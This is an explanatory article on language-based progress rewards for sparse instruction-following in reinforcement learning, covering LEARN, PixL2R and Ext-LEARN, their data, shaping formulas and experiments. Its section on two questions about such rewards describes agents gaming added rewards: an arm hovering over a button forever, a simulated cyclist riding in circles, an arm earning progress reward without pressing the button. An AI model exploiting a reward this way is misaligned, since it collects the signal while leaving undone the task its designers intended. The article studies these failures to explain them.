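# Language-based progress rewards for sparse instruction-following tasks

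## Sparse instruction rewards and what a progress reward adds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When the task is to carry out an instruction in ordinary language, the reward is usually sparse, meaning the program receives a positive number once it has carried out the instruction and zero at every other moment. A language-based progress reward is an extra reward that gives the program feedback before it finishes. Engineers train a model that compares the program's behaviour so far with the words of the instruction and outputs a score. The program gains a little reward when the score rises and loses a little when it falls. Researchers have tried this technique mostly on video games and robot arms.

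*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) gives a typical case. A simulated robot arm at a table with several objects is instructed to "press the green button". It receives a reward of 1 when it presses that button and 0 otherwise, whether the gripper is waving in the air, turning a faucet or hovering a centimetre above the right button.

Engineers like sparse rewards because they are easy to write. For a button-pressing task, it is enough to check whether the button has gone in. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that most robotic learning systems still rely on a success signal at the end of the task. A robot cannot tell from that signal alone whether its current movement advances the task, changes nothing or undoes earlier progress.

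### The setting in reinforcement-learning terms

The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each time step, it receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The state might contain the positions of the gripper and the objects, or camera images. In Goyal and colleagues' simulation, an action consists of four numbers, three that move the gripper through space and one that sets the force of its grip. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to a final step, after which the arm starts over.

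Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the episode ends when the button goes down. If the arm presses the green button with its third action, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Pressing it with the tenth action gives 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and never pressing it gives 0. A policy that presses the button with the third action in half of its episodes and fails in the other half has an expected return of about 0.41. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, so here it presses the correct button in as few actions as possible.

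A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, rewards and a discount factor. An instruction-following task adds a sentence to an MDP. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as "MDP+L", where L is a language command that describes the intended behaviour. The command may name a result, as in "press the green button", or a way of acting, as in their video game example, "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

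The environment's reward still defines success here, and the instruction only helps the agent get there sooner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this case from one in which there is no task reward and a model of language has to determine whether the agent has succeeded.

### Why random exploration rarely finds the button

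An untrained agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it acts more or less at random until a reward arrives. How long that takes depends on how many things have to go right in a row. Simplify the arm so that it has four possible actions per step, and suppose that only one sequence of ten actions ends with the green button pressed. A random agent finds the sequence with probability

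(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

On average, the agent needs about a million episodes, or ten million steps, before it receives its first reward. Goyal and colleagues gave each training run 500,000 steps, enough for 50,000 ten-step episodes. The chance that at least one of those episodes succeeds is a little under 5%. Until the first success, every return is 0, so an episode with nine right choices gives the learning algorithm the same signal as an episode with none, and the algorithm cannot build on the better one.

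A real arm can reach the button by many routes, so the task is easier than this calculation suggests. Other features make it harder: the actions are continuous, an episode in the simulation can last 500 steps, and there are other objects on the table. With only the sparse reward, the agent may have to learn to approach and handle several of these objects before it discovers which one is rewarded. The example is mainly useful for showing how quickly the expected wait grows, since each additional choice that has to be right multiplies it by four.

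The same thing happens in practice in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn its first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross the room, climb down again, cross back, climb up and take a key. Falling or touching the patrolling skull is fatal. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the game with A3C, a standard algorithm at the time. After more than 200 million frames, the agent still scored 0 and tended to take actions that got it killed almost immediately.

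If the simplified arm also earns a reward after the first five right choices, a random agent reaches that reward about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 episodes. Once it learns to repeat the first half reliably, it needs about another thousand episodes to find the second, so the wait falls from a million episodes to roughly two thousand. This calculation is idealised, since someone must know where the halfway point is and the agent must learn the first half perfectly, but the shorter wait explains most of the appeal of rewarding progress.

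### Turning an instruction into a reward

An extra reward of this sort is called a shaping reward. Engineers have long written them by hand, for instance by rewarding the arm according to the distance between gripper and button. This requires access to the coordinates, a new formula for each task, and a lot of tuning. Demonstrations can also guide the robot, but somebody has to steer it through them. Writing a sentence takes almost no effort and no training in robotics.

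The difficulty is turning a sentence into a numerical reward. Methods derived from Goyal and colleagues' work do this in two steps.

Progress-reward methods first train a progress model, a network that scores how far a piece of behaviour has advanced an instruction. The training data pair recordings of behaviour with either their own descriptions, as matching examples, or descriptions of other tasks, as mismatches. The network learns from many such pairs to output, for the instruction "press the green button", a high score for arm movements that press the button and a low score for movements that turn on a faucet. The recordings need not come from the task the agent will later face, so one model can serve many tasks as long as their objects and vocabulary stay close to the training data.

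The agent then learns a new task through ordinary reinforcement learning, with the task's instruction provided. At every step, the progress model scores the agent's behaviour so far against the instruction, and a formula converts the score into a shaping reward, which is added to the task reward. Nothing else changes, so any standard learning algorithm works.

The choice of formula matters more than it may seem to. The obvious option is to pay the agent the score itself at every step. Goyal and colleagues chose instead to pay for the change in the score, with a formula that they took from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ(s), the potential, be a number for each state s that is meant to be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping pays it

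F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A language-based progress reward uses the score as Φ. The score depends on what the arm has done since the start of the episode, so the state here has to include that history.

With γ still at 0.9, if the arm moves towards the green button and the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, and it arrives long before any press. If the arm then backs away and the score drops to 0.2 again, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. Discounted to the start, the two rewards add up to 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.32, or about −0.04, so the arm cannot gain reward by going back and forth. Ng and colleagues' central result is that, under certain conditions, shaping of this form does not change the set of optimal policies, a property called policy invariance.

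### From hand-written checks to learned scores

In 2004, Kuhlmann and others turned English advice into rules that raised or lowered the probability of a simulated soccer player's actions. Kaplan and colleagues later used language to give rewards instead. They believed they were the first to guide reinforcement learning with natural-language instructions, but Goyal and colleagues point out that Kuhlmann and others had done so earlier.

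Kaplan and colleagues started without any language, on the game *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. A hand-written template-matching program located the ball and the paddle in each picture, and the agent earned a bonus when the paddle was under the ball and a penalty when it lost a life. After 12,000 training iterations, the agent scored more than 120 points, over three times as many as plain A3C. The plain agent had caught up by 36,000 iterations and was ahead after 100,000, so the extra rewards may have sped up early learning but later held the agent back. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that staying under the ball is a poor strategy once the ball outruns the paddle, and that a bonus adds little because *Breakout* already rewards every broken brick. They did not test either explanation.

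On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a similar pilot with bonuses for reaching hand-picked spots in the first room raised the mean score from 0 to 400. For the final agent, the researchers replaced the hand-written check with a learned one. They played through the game several times and used template-matching code to label each short run of frames with the commands it satisfied, such as "climb down the ladder" or "get the key". They then trained a network on 15,000 of these frames. The network turns a pair of successive frames into one vector and a command into another, and the dot product of the two vectors should be positive when the frames satisfy the command and negative otherwise. The agent then worked through an ordered list of commands. Whenever the dot product for the current command became positive, the agent received a bonus and moved on to the next command.

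This agent scored 500 points after 10 million frames. The best score Kaplan and colleagues could find for another method at that stage was 76. After 60 million frames the agent reached 3,500, against 2,500 for the leading entry on a public leaderboard. The network's error rate also stayed low on a room absent from its training data.

The comparison favors the method, as they partly acknowledge, because no competing agent had instructions. The instructions amounted to a walkthrough, with 21 commands for the first room alone. An agent that used no language, only a bonus for exploring, had already reached 6,600 points, though it took 100 million frames. It is fair to conclude that intermediate rewards helped an agent that otherwise learned nothing. It is harder to say how much language contributed, because the pilot with hand-picked spots and no language had already got the agent out of the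 first room.

Later work was shaped by two limits of this design. Somebody had to write code for each game to produce the labels, and the agent earned nothing for partly completing a command. Goyal and colleagues dropped the template code and paid crowd workers to describe recordings in their own words. Their LEARN (2019) scores how well the agent's actions match a sentence, and their PixL2R (2020) scores how well camera frames match it. Both give a graded score while the agent is still carrying out a single instruction.

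### Two questions about any such reward

The added reward can easily change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose that the arm receives the raw score at every step, that hovering over the green button scores 0.5, and that the episode continues until the button is pressed. With γ at 0.9, hovering forever has a return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. Pressing the button immediately brings the task reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the arm receives no further reward. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore to hover, and more training will make the arm better at hovering rather than teach it to press the button.

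An agent may be able to collect the added reward without doing the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, warns against rewarding subgoals for this reason. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) retells a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but gave no penalty for riding away, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues trace some of these failures to shaping rewards that are not differences of potentials. A penalty for riding away would have stopped the cyclist from gaining reward by circling.

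Such a formula would not close every loophole. It can guarantee something about the optimal policies, but training stops after a finite number of steps and may never find an optimal policy. The score also comes from a network that makes mistakes. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the button, a near miss and a press may produce almost the same frames, and therefore almost the same score. The arm can then earn most of the progress reward without touching the green button.

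## LEARN: scoring the agent's actions against the instruction

LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) compares an instruction with a summary of the actions the agent has taken. It uses no images, so a blocked camera view cannot mislead it. Goyal and colleagues built it for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has 18 actions, including LEFT, DOWN, JUMP and JUMP-LEFT.

### Clips and descriptions

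The training data came from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, a public collection of games played by people. Goyal and colleagues took 20 recordings of *Montezuma's Revenge*, about 183,000 frames, and cut them into 2,708 overlapping clips of three seconds each. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to describe the clips. Each worker watched a minute or two of the game, then wrote what they would tell a friend who wanted to play as shown in each of six clips.

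Three people described each clip, which should give 8,124 descriptions. The researchers discarded a worker's whole set of six descriptions if it contained generic remarks such as "Good game!" or if all six were nearly the same. This left 6,870 descriptions. Nobody checked whether they matched their clips or corrected the spelling, so the data include "climbling down the ladder", "ladder dwon and running this away" and the single word "wait".

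### From actions to a relatedness score

LEARN receives the agent's actions as an action-frequency vector rather than one by one. The vector has 18 numbers, each giving the fraction of time steps the agent spent on one action. In an example from Goyal and colleagues' conference slides, every entry is 0 before the agent acts. After one LEFT, the entry for LEFT is 1. If the agent then chooses UP, the entries for LEFT and UP are both 0.5, and after a second UP they are about 0.33 and 0.67.

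To make a positive training example, the researchers picked two random moments in a recording, computed the vector for the actions between them and paired it with the recording's description. They made negative examples by either pairing a real vector with a description drawn at random from the rest of the data or pairing the real description with a random vector.

These labels are rough. If a worker wrote "go left and down the ladder", a segment that covers only the walk to the left still counts as a match. A randomly drawn description counts as a mismatch even if it happens to fit the actions, which can easily occur with a description like "go left" that suits many moments in the game. The random vectors are probably useful because an untrained agent chooses its actions more or less at random, and the network needs to train on such mixtures to give them low scores.

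The first level of the game has 24 rooms. The researchers used 14 for training and kept the other 10 for validation and testing, which gave them 160,000 training pairs and 40,000 validation pairs. Both groups of rooms contain the same kinds of objects, in different layouts.

The network is small. A few layers turn the action-frequency vector into an internal code, and a language encoder does the same for the sentence. Goyal and colleagues tried three encoders: a pretrained sentence model, a recurrent network that starts from pretrained word vectors, and a recurrent network that learns them from scratch. Further layers combine the two codes and output probabilities for RELATED and UNRELATED that add up to 1. The network receives the actions as positions 0 to 17 in a list, without names, so it must learn from the examples which position corresponds to the word "left".

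### From the score to a reward

While the agent learns a new task, the instruction stays fixed and the action-frequency vector changes at every step. Let f_t be the vector after t actions. The potential is

φ(f_t) = p(RELATED) − p(UNRELATED).

It lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when the network considers a match and a mismatch equally likely. The potential-based shaping reward for action t is

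R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}).

The agent receives the task reward plus λR_lang, where λ is a weight the researchers choose. The example command in the code repository, prasoongoyal's *rl-learn*, sets λ to 1, which puts the potential on the same scale as the task reward of 1. Goyal and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal under the task reward alone remains optimal under the combined reward.

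Suppose the instruction is "go left and down the ladder" and the agent has taken ten actions: five LEFT, two DOWN, two RIGHT and one JUMP. The vector has 0.5 for LEFT, 0.2 for DOWN, 0.2 for RIGHT and 0.1 for JUMP. If we replace the trained network with a simple rule that sets p(RELATED) to the combined share of LEFT and DOWN, p(RELATED) is 0.7 and the potential is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

If the next action is DOWN, eight of eleven actions fit the instruction. The potential rises from 0.4 to about 0.455, so with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.455 − 0.4, or about 0.01. If the next action is RIGHT, only seven of eleven fit. The potential falls to about 0.273, and the shaping reward is about −0.15. The agent therefore gets immediate feedback that DOWN was the better choice.

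### Why later actions count for less

Every new action enters an average over the whole episode so far, which makes its effect smaller and smaller. Write e_a for the vector that has 1 for the action just taken and 0 elsewhere. After t − 1 actions, the count of each action is (t − 1)f_{t−1}. The new action adds e_a to the counts, and dividing by t gives the new shares:

f_t = ((t − 1)f_{t−1} + e_a)/t = f_{t−1} + (e_a − f_{t−1})/t.

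Every entry of e_a − f_{t−1} lies between −1 and 1, so no share can change by more than 1/t. The tenth action can change a share by at most 0.1, and the five-hundredth by at most 0.002. The trained network is more complicated than the stand-in, but if its output varies smoothly with its input, the change in the potential also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

The table continues the invented example. The agent keeps the same mix of actions (50% LEFT, 20% DOWN, 20% RIGHT and 10% JUMP) for 10, 100 or 500 steps and then chooses DOWN or RIGHT.

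| Actions so far | Shaping reward for DOWN | Shaping reward for RIGHT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | −0.155 | 0.164 |
| 100 | −0.035 | −0.052 | 0.018 |
| 500 | −0.039 | −0.043 | 0.004 |

After 100 actions, even the correct choice brings a negative reward because of the discount factor. When the potential stays at 0.4, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 whatever the agent does. Only the difference between the two choices' rewards helps the agent choose, and in this example that difference is 2γ/t.

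A bad start therefore lowers the score for a long time. Suppose an agent wanders for 100 steps, 20 of which are LEFT or DOWN, and then takes ten correct actions in a row. With the stand-in, p(RELATED) rises from 0.20 to only 0.27. An agent that took the same ten actions at the start of the episode would have a score of 1. In a long task, each action changes the score least towards the end, when the agent may be only a few actions from the goal.

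### What the action counts leave out

The vector does not record the order of actions. Three LEFTs followed by two DOWNs produce the same vector as two DOWNs followed by three LEFTs, although only one of these may lead down the ladder. For "Jump over the skull while going to the left", the slides say that six LEFTs with a JUMP in the middle should score high. The same seven actions with the JUMP first would get the same score, even if the agent then walked into the skull.

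LEARN also has no information about objects or positions. It cannot detect whether the agent is near a ladder, so it cannot make proper use of "Go towards the ladder" or "avoid the skulls". An agent that pushes against a wall for 20 steps gets the same credit for LEFT as one that crosses the room. Zhang and colleagues describe the general difficulty that similar actions can advance a task by very different amounts, depending on the situation and the goal.

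These gaps would be severe for "press the green button", because the arm makes much the same movements when it presses a red button beside the green one. The original LEARN could not even represent those movements, because the arm's actions are continuous numbers and it hardly ever repeats one exactly. Goyal's dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, lists the restriction to discrete actions among the method's main limits, along with the loss of order and of any information about the state.

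Goyal and colleagues suggest that action counts work in *Montezuma's Revenge* because most objects there allow only one kind of interaction. A player who chooses DOWN many times is probably on a ladder or a rope. Their tasks also have a fixed start and goal, so roughly the same mix of actions succeeds in every episode. Action counts are less informative where the layout varies, as in BabyAI, a grid world with randomly placed distractor objects. *ELLA* (2021) used LEARN as a baseline there.

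### The experiment on 15 tasks

Goyal and colleagues defined 15 sparse-reward tasks in various rooms of the game. In each, the agent had to get from the start to the goal while dealing with objects on the way. They recorded one solution per task and asked crowd workers to describe it, which gave three instructions for each task. One was "Jump Pick Up The Coin And Down To Step The Ladder". The agent received the instructions but never the recorded solutions.

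The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps per run. For each task, the researchers ran PPO ten times with the task reward alone and ten times with each of the three instructions. They chose the language encoder and λ for each task by comparing settings on the other 14 tasks, so they did not tune the method on the task they were testing.

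By the end of training, the agents with language rewards had completed the task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 for the agents without them. Goyal and colleagues call this a 60% improvement, but their figures give 69%. The agents with language rewards reached 903 successes after 358,464 steps, about 28% fewer than the others needed.

These averages depend heavily on the easiest tasks. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) describes the success curves for two of the 15 tasks. On task 4, climbing down a ladder, LEARN appears to have reached almost 12,000 successes (the caption has "12,00") and plain PPO about 6,000. On task 6, which is more complicated, LEARN reached fewer than 90. If these readings are right, task 4 alone contributes about 400 (6,000 divided by 15) to the gap of 626 between the two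 averages.

The results for individual tasks are therefore more informative. To measure learning speed, Goyal and colleagues plotted the number of successes against the number of steps and computed the area under the curve, which is larger when successes come early. By this measure, language rewards significantly improved learning in 11 of the 15 tasks, worsened it in 1, and made no significant difference in the other 3. With the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 15 tests, so the benefit was not confined to task 4.

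The researchers also stopped the training and let each agent play for another 10,000 steps. The agents trained with language rewards had significantly more successes in 8 of the 15 tasks, and the difference was not significant in the other 7. Averaged over all tasks, they succeeded more than twice as often.

This is good evidence that LEARN helps plain PPO on short tasks in this game, but plain PPO is a weak baseline because it has no special method for exploring. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* that earlier successes of language-based rewards came from comparisons with such baselines.

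### Which actions raised the score

To find out what LEARN had learned, Goyal and colleagues measured how its score correlated with each action's share of the agent's actions during training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher share always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower score, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. The table gives the results for the most relevant actions in three tasks.

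| Task | Instruction | LEFT | RIGHT | DOWN | JUMP | JUMP-LEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | climb down the ladder | −0.55 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| 6 | left, under the skulls, then down the ladder (shortened here) | 0.33 | −0.43 | 0.16 | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| 6 | go to the left and then go down the ladder | 0.28 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 6 | move to the left and go under the skulls | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
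| 14 | Jump once then down | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 14 | go down the rope and to the bottom | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 14 | jump once and climb down the stick | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In task 4, every common action except DOWN has a clearly negative correlation, and DOWN's is close to zero. The reward therefore seems to have helped mainly by discouraging the other actions, which is also how Goyal and colleagues interpret it.

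All three instructions for Task 6 describe the same route, but only two mention the ladder. With those two, the score rises as the agent uses LEFT and DOWN more. With the third, the score falls sharply as the agent uses DOWN more, although the agent has to climb down to finish. The first two instructions significantly sped up learning, and the third did not. LEARN interpreted the third instruction reasonably well, but the instruction was incomplete. Someone writing instructions for such a system can therefore hold the agent back by omitting a step that seems obvious.

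Language rewards slowed learning only in Task 14. For "Jump once then down", the score hardly changes with JUMP but rises with LEFT and JUMP-LEFT, which the instruction does not mention. Goyal and colleagues found that LEARN generally handled the word "jump" poorly, and they offer two likely reasons. Players usually jump while moving left or right, so JUMP tends to occur with LEFT and RIGHT in the data. People also write "jump" for three actions, JUMP, JUMP-LEFT and JUMP-RIGHT, which are separate entries in the vector.

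This explanation does not cover the whole failure, because the score for "go down the rope and to the bottom" also rises more with LEFT and RIGHT than with DOWN, although the instruction contains no "jump". Goyal and colleagues do not discuss this case. Descriptions of ropes may have been rarer in the training data than descriptions of ladders, or players may often have moved sideways just before or after using a rope.

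### Adding noise to the potential

A learned score will always contain errors, so Goyal and colleagues tested how much error the method tolerates. They added Gaussian noise with mean 0 to the potential, varying the standard deviation from 0.01 to 1. Since the potential only ranges from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation near 1 can easily turn a good score into a bad one. According to the text, the results are for task 8 alone, although the figure caption mentions an average over all tasks. Even with a good deal of noise, the agent learned faster than it did without language rewards, and the researchers conclude that LEARN's predictions are fairly robust.

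The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the agent can learn despite random noise in the score. Such noise raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so its effects largely cancel over thousands of steps. In task 14, however, LEARN gave higher scores to the wrong actions in episode after episode, and more training does not average out consistent errors like these.

### Ext-LEARN: replacing action counts with video

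Progress models have since moved away from action counts. Zhang and colleagues sort the inputs of recent models into single observations, sequences of observations, comparisons between states, and information taken directly from a simulator. Cao and colleagues' Ext-LEARN uses the same clips, descriptions and 15 tasks as LEARN, but scores video frames instead of action frequencies.

Ext-LEARN samples 15 evenly spaced frames from each 150-frame clip. A pretrained image model turns each sampled frame into a vector, and BERT, a pretrained language model, does the same for each word of the instruction. Cao and colleagues kept both models fixed during training. Two transformers, networks that relate the items in a sequence to one another, then process the frame vectors and word vectors separately. The system averages each transformer's output vectors, joins the two averages, and uses them to predict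 whether the clip matches the instruction.

Cao and colleagues also made their negative examples differently, by pairing a clip with the description of another part of the same recording. These mismatches are often harder to recognise than LEARN's, because both parts may show the same room and objects. They had about 12,000 pairs, half of them matches and half mismatches.

Agents with Ext-LEARN's reward averaged about 1,760 successes after 500,000 steps, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. They reached 1,500 after about 420,000 steps. On task 4, they had about 14,000 successes and LEARN had almost 12,000. On task 6, they had about 120 and LEARN had almost 90. Task 4 again has a large influence on the average, accounting for roughly half of the difference between the two methods.

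Cao and colleagues report no significance tests, so it is uncertain whether a gain of this size would recur in new runs. Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. They report about 800 successes for the agent without language rewards in the text and 850 in a caption, while Goyal and colleagues reported 903. Cao and colleagues claim a 90% improvement over this agent, but an increase from 800 or 850 to 1,760 is more than 100%.

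Ext-LEARN's classification accuracy is harder to reconcile with the result. It classified 67% of pairs correctly, where guessing would achieve 50%, while Cao and colleagues report about 82% for LEARN. Part of the gap may be due to Ext-LEARN's harder negative examples, in which case the two percentages are not comparable. It is also possible that a weaker classifier gives more useful rewards if it can recognise where the agent is. This cannot be determined from the experiment, because Cao and colleagues also changed the language encoder, the network and the negative examples when they replaced the action counts with video.

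## PixL2R: scoring camera frames against the instruction

Goyal and colleagues' PixL2R (Pixels and Language to Reward) replaced LEARN's action counts with camera frames three years before Ext-LEARN. The rest of the method stayed the same, including the use of the score as the potential.

Camera frames show where the objects are, which affects how the arm should move. To press a green button, the arm has to move left if the button is to the left of the gripper and right if it is to the right. The instruction is the same in both layouts, so a network that compares it only with the movements cannot learn a rule that works in both. Goyal and colleagues give this as their main reason for including the state.

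Using frames also removes LEARN's restriction to discrete actions, because PixL2R receives only the visible results of the arm's commands. And because the button is in the picture, the network can connect the words "green" and "button" to part of the image. But the gripper can block a camera's view, and two different situations can look the same from one angle.

### From three cameras to one score

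PixL2R therefore uses three cameras. Each has its own convolutional network, a standard type of network for images, which turns every frame into a fixed-length vector. The system joins the three vectors from each moment and passes the resulting sequence through an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes items in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The LSTM outputs a single vector that summarises what the arm has done so far.

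A separate LSTM processes the instruction, using a learned vector for each word. Two final layers take the summaries of the video and the sentence and produce the relatedness score. Goyal and colleagues trained all these parts together. They tried eight random combinations of layer sizes and kept the network that did best on validation data.

The network combines the video and the instruction only in those last layers. The video part summarises the scene without access to the instruction, so its summary must cover the button, the faucet and the window in case the instruction mentions one of them. This is manageable with a few objects on a table. For more complex scenes, Goyal and colleagues suggest an attention mechanism, which would let the network match particular words with particular regions and moments of the video.

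### Videos and descriptions

The data come from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Goyal and colleagues chose 13 tasks involving nine objects. Four of the objects are used in two tasks each, such as opening and closing a window.

Meta-World puts only one object on the table, so the researchers added others. They placed the task's object at a random spot, then kept adding objects at random spots until a new spot fell too close to an object already there. They made 100 such scenarios per task, or 1,300 in all, with varying numbers of objects.

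Goyal and colleagues trained a separate policy on each scenario with PPO and recorded one successful attempt as its video. The median video has 131 frames. The policies learned from Meta-World's dense rewards, which are written by hand and give feedback at every step, so the training data depended on the kind of reward design that language is supposed to spare people. They point out that human demonstrations would work equally well, but people would have to provide them.

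Workers on Mechanical Turk described the videos. Each worker first had to pick the right description of an example video from four options, then described five videos of different tasks. Because the simulated objects are crude, the researchers showed the workers photographs of the real objects they represent. This did not always help, and one worker described the toaster task as "Pull the red box out slightly in blue square."

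The result was 520 descriptions, about 40 per task. Most mention only the object that the arm handles, so a description written for one scenario also fits the other 99 scenarios of the same task. After setting aside descriptions for validation and testing, the researchers had about 32 per task for training. Pairing these with the task's 79 training scenarios gives roughly 2,500 matching pairs per task.

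Some of the descriptions are ambiguous. "Push the green button" and "push in the green button" belong to two different tasks, and another worker described the second task as "Turn on the coffee maker". One task has both "Close the door" and "Open the door" as descriptions, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### Why the mismatches name an object on the table

To learn what a match is, the network also needs examples of videos with the wrong description. Goyal and colleagues avoided the easy method of pairing a video with the description of another task chosen at random, because the network could then tell matches from mismatches without using the arm's movements.

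Suppose three of the nine objects are on the table and, for simplicity, each object has one task. The video shows the arm turning the faucet. A mismatched description names one of the other eight objects, and only two of those are on the table, so the named object is missing from the scene in 75% of mismatches. A network that outputs "match" whenever it detects the named object would correctly classify every matching pair and 75% of the mismatches. If half of the pairs are matches, its accuracy would be 87.5%.

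Such a network could not measure progress. The green button is on the table in every frame, so the score would stay the same whether the arm pressed the button, turned the faucet or did nothing.

Goyal and colleagues instead paired each video with a description of a task for another object in the same scene. For example, a video of the arm turning the faucet, with a green button nearby, is a mismatch for "press the green button". The named object is now present in both matches and mismatches, so a network that only detects objects gets every mismatch wrong, and its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than guessing. To do better, it has to detect which object the arm is handling. The researchers used descriptions of any of the other 12 tasks only when a scene contained a single object.

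Later work uses a similar idea to test finished models. The score should change when the same video is paired with a different instruction, a property Zhang and colleagues call "task grounding." They warn that a score can rise smoothly and plausibly throughout a video even if the instruction has no effect on it.

The pairing rule has two side effects that Goyal and colleagues do not discuss. It produces few mismatches between two tasks for the same object. If the arm opens the window, "close the window" can serve as a mismatch only when the window is alone on the table, and even then the mismatch may instead come from any of 11 other tasks. The rule can also produce contradictory labels when descriptions are ambiguous. If a scene contains both the button and the coffee machine, "push the green button" may count as a match for a video and "push in the green button" as a mismatch for the same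 video, and no network can learn to get both right.

### Training on unfinished attempts

While the agent is learning, PixL2R has to score unfinished attempts, so Goyal and colleagues trained it on shortened videos. For a video of L frames, they picked l at random between 1 and L and used only the first l frames.

When training its network, PixL2R also keeps each video frame with a probability of 0.1, which shrinks a median video of 131 frames to about 13. This speeds up training, and because the selected frames differ each time, it makes the network less sensitive to small variations in the movement. When the agent is learning, the network receives every tenth frame.

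Goyal and colleagues first trained the network as a classifier, with the same two outputs and the same potential as LEARN. But the start of a video often fits several instructions. An arm that has just begun to move might be heading for the button or the faucet next to it, yet the video still needs a definite label. In preliminary tests, adding partial videos to the training data made the classifier worse at judging complete ones.

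They therefore tried a second training target, in which the network predicts a single number between −1 and 1:

target = s · l/L,

where s is +1 for a matching description and −1 for a mismatch. The table gives the targets for a video of 130 frames. The last column shows the squared error when the network gets the size of the number right but the sign wrong, so that it takes a match for a mismatch or the reverse.

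| Part of the video seen | Frames seen | Target for a match | Target for a mismatch | Squared error for the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 65 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 130 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

A wrong guess after 13 frames adds a hundredth as much to the regression network's loss as the same mistake after all 130. But the classifier's penalty for assigning a probability of 0.9 to the wrong class is the same after 13 frames as after 130.

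The new target also changes what the score measures. Suppose that the network has seen a fraction x of a video, can tell how large x is, and estimates the probability of a match at p. To minimise the squared error, it should output the average of the two possible targets, weighted by their probabilities:

p · x + (1 − p) · (−x) = (2p − 1) · x.

The classifier's potential is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The regression target therefore gives the same potential multiplied by x, the fraction of the video already seen.

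If the arm is 30% of the way through and clearly heading for the green button, so that p is 0.95, the classifier's potential is already 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1 during the rest of the attempt. The regression potential is 0.27, which leaves most of the reward for the remaining 70%. The classifier estimates whether the arm is doing the right task, while the regression model also estimates how far it has got. Each frame of a matching video adds the same amount, 1/L, to the regression target, whereas LEARN's score changes least near the end of a long episode.

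The method's weak point is its target, l/L, which measures time. If the arm spends half of the video lining up with the button, the target rises by 0.5 while the arm barely moves. Many newer progress models also use elapsed time as a label, although Zhang and colleagues object that real tasks rarely advance at an even pace.

The videos also lack failed attempts, such as the arm reaching for the green button and missing, because each one shows a trained policy succeeding at something. The closest example is a matching video that stops just before the press, and its target is high. Five frames before the end of a 130-frame video, the target is 125/130, or about 0.96.

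The videos also do not resemble the behaviour of an agent that has just started to learn. LEARN's training data included random mixtures of actions as mismatched examples, but PixL2R's training data has nothing comparable, so the network has to score aimless movements after training only on purposeful ones. Goyal and colleagues suggest that training the network further on the agent's own attempts might improve it.

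### The experiment

Goyal and colleagues set aside three scenarios per task for testing, 39 in total. In each, they trained policies with PPO for 500,000 steps, with at most 500 steps per episode and a random starting position for the gripper. They first ran PPO without language, 15 times with the sparse reward and 15 times with Meta-World's dense reward.

They then kept only the 16 scenarios in which the dense reward produced significantly more successes than the sparse one. They presume that the other 23 were either easy enough to learn from the sparse reward or too hard to learn within 500,000 steps even with the dense one.

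For the 16 remaining scenarios, they added the reward from the regression version of PixL2R. They ran PPO five times with each of a scenario's three test descriptions, again giving 15 runs per scenario, and counted the successful episodes throughout training.

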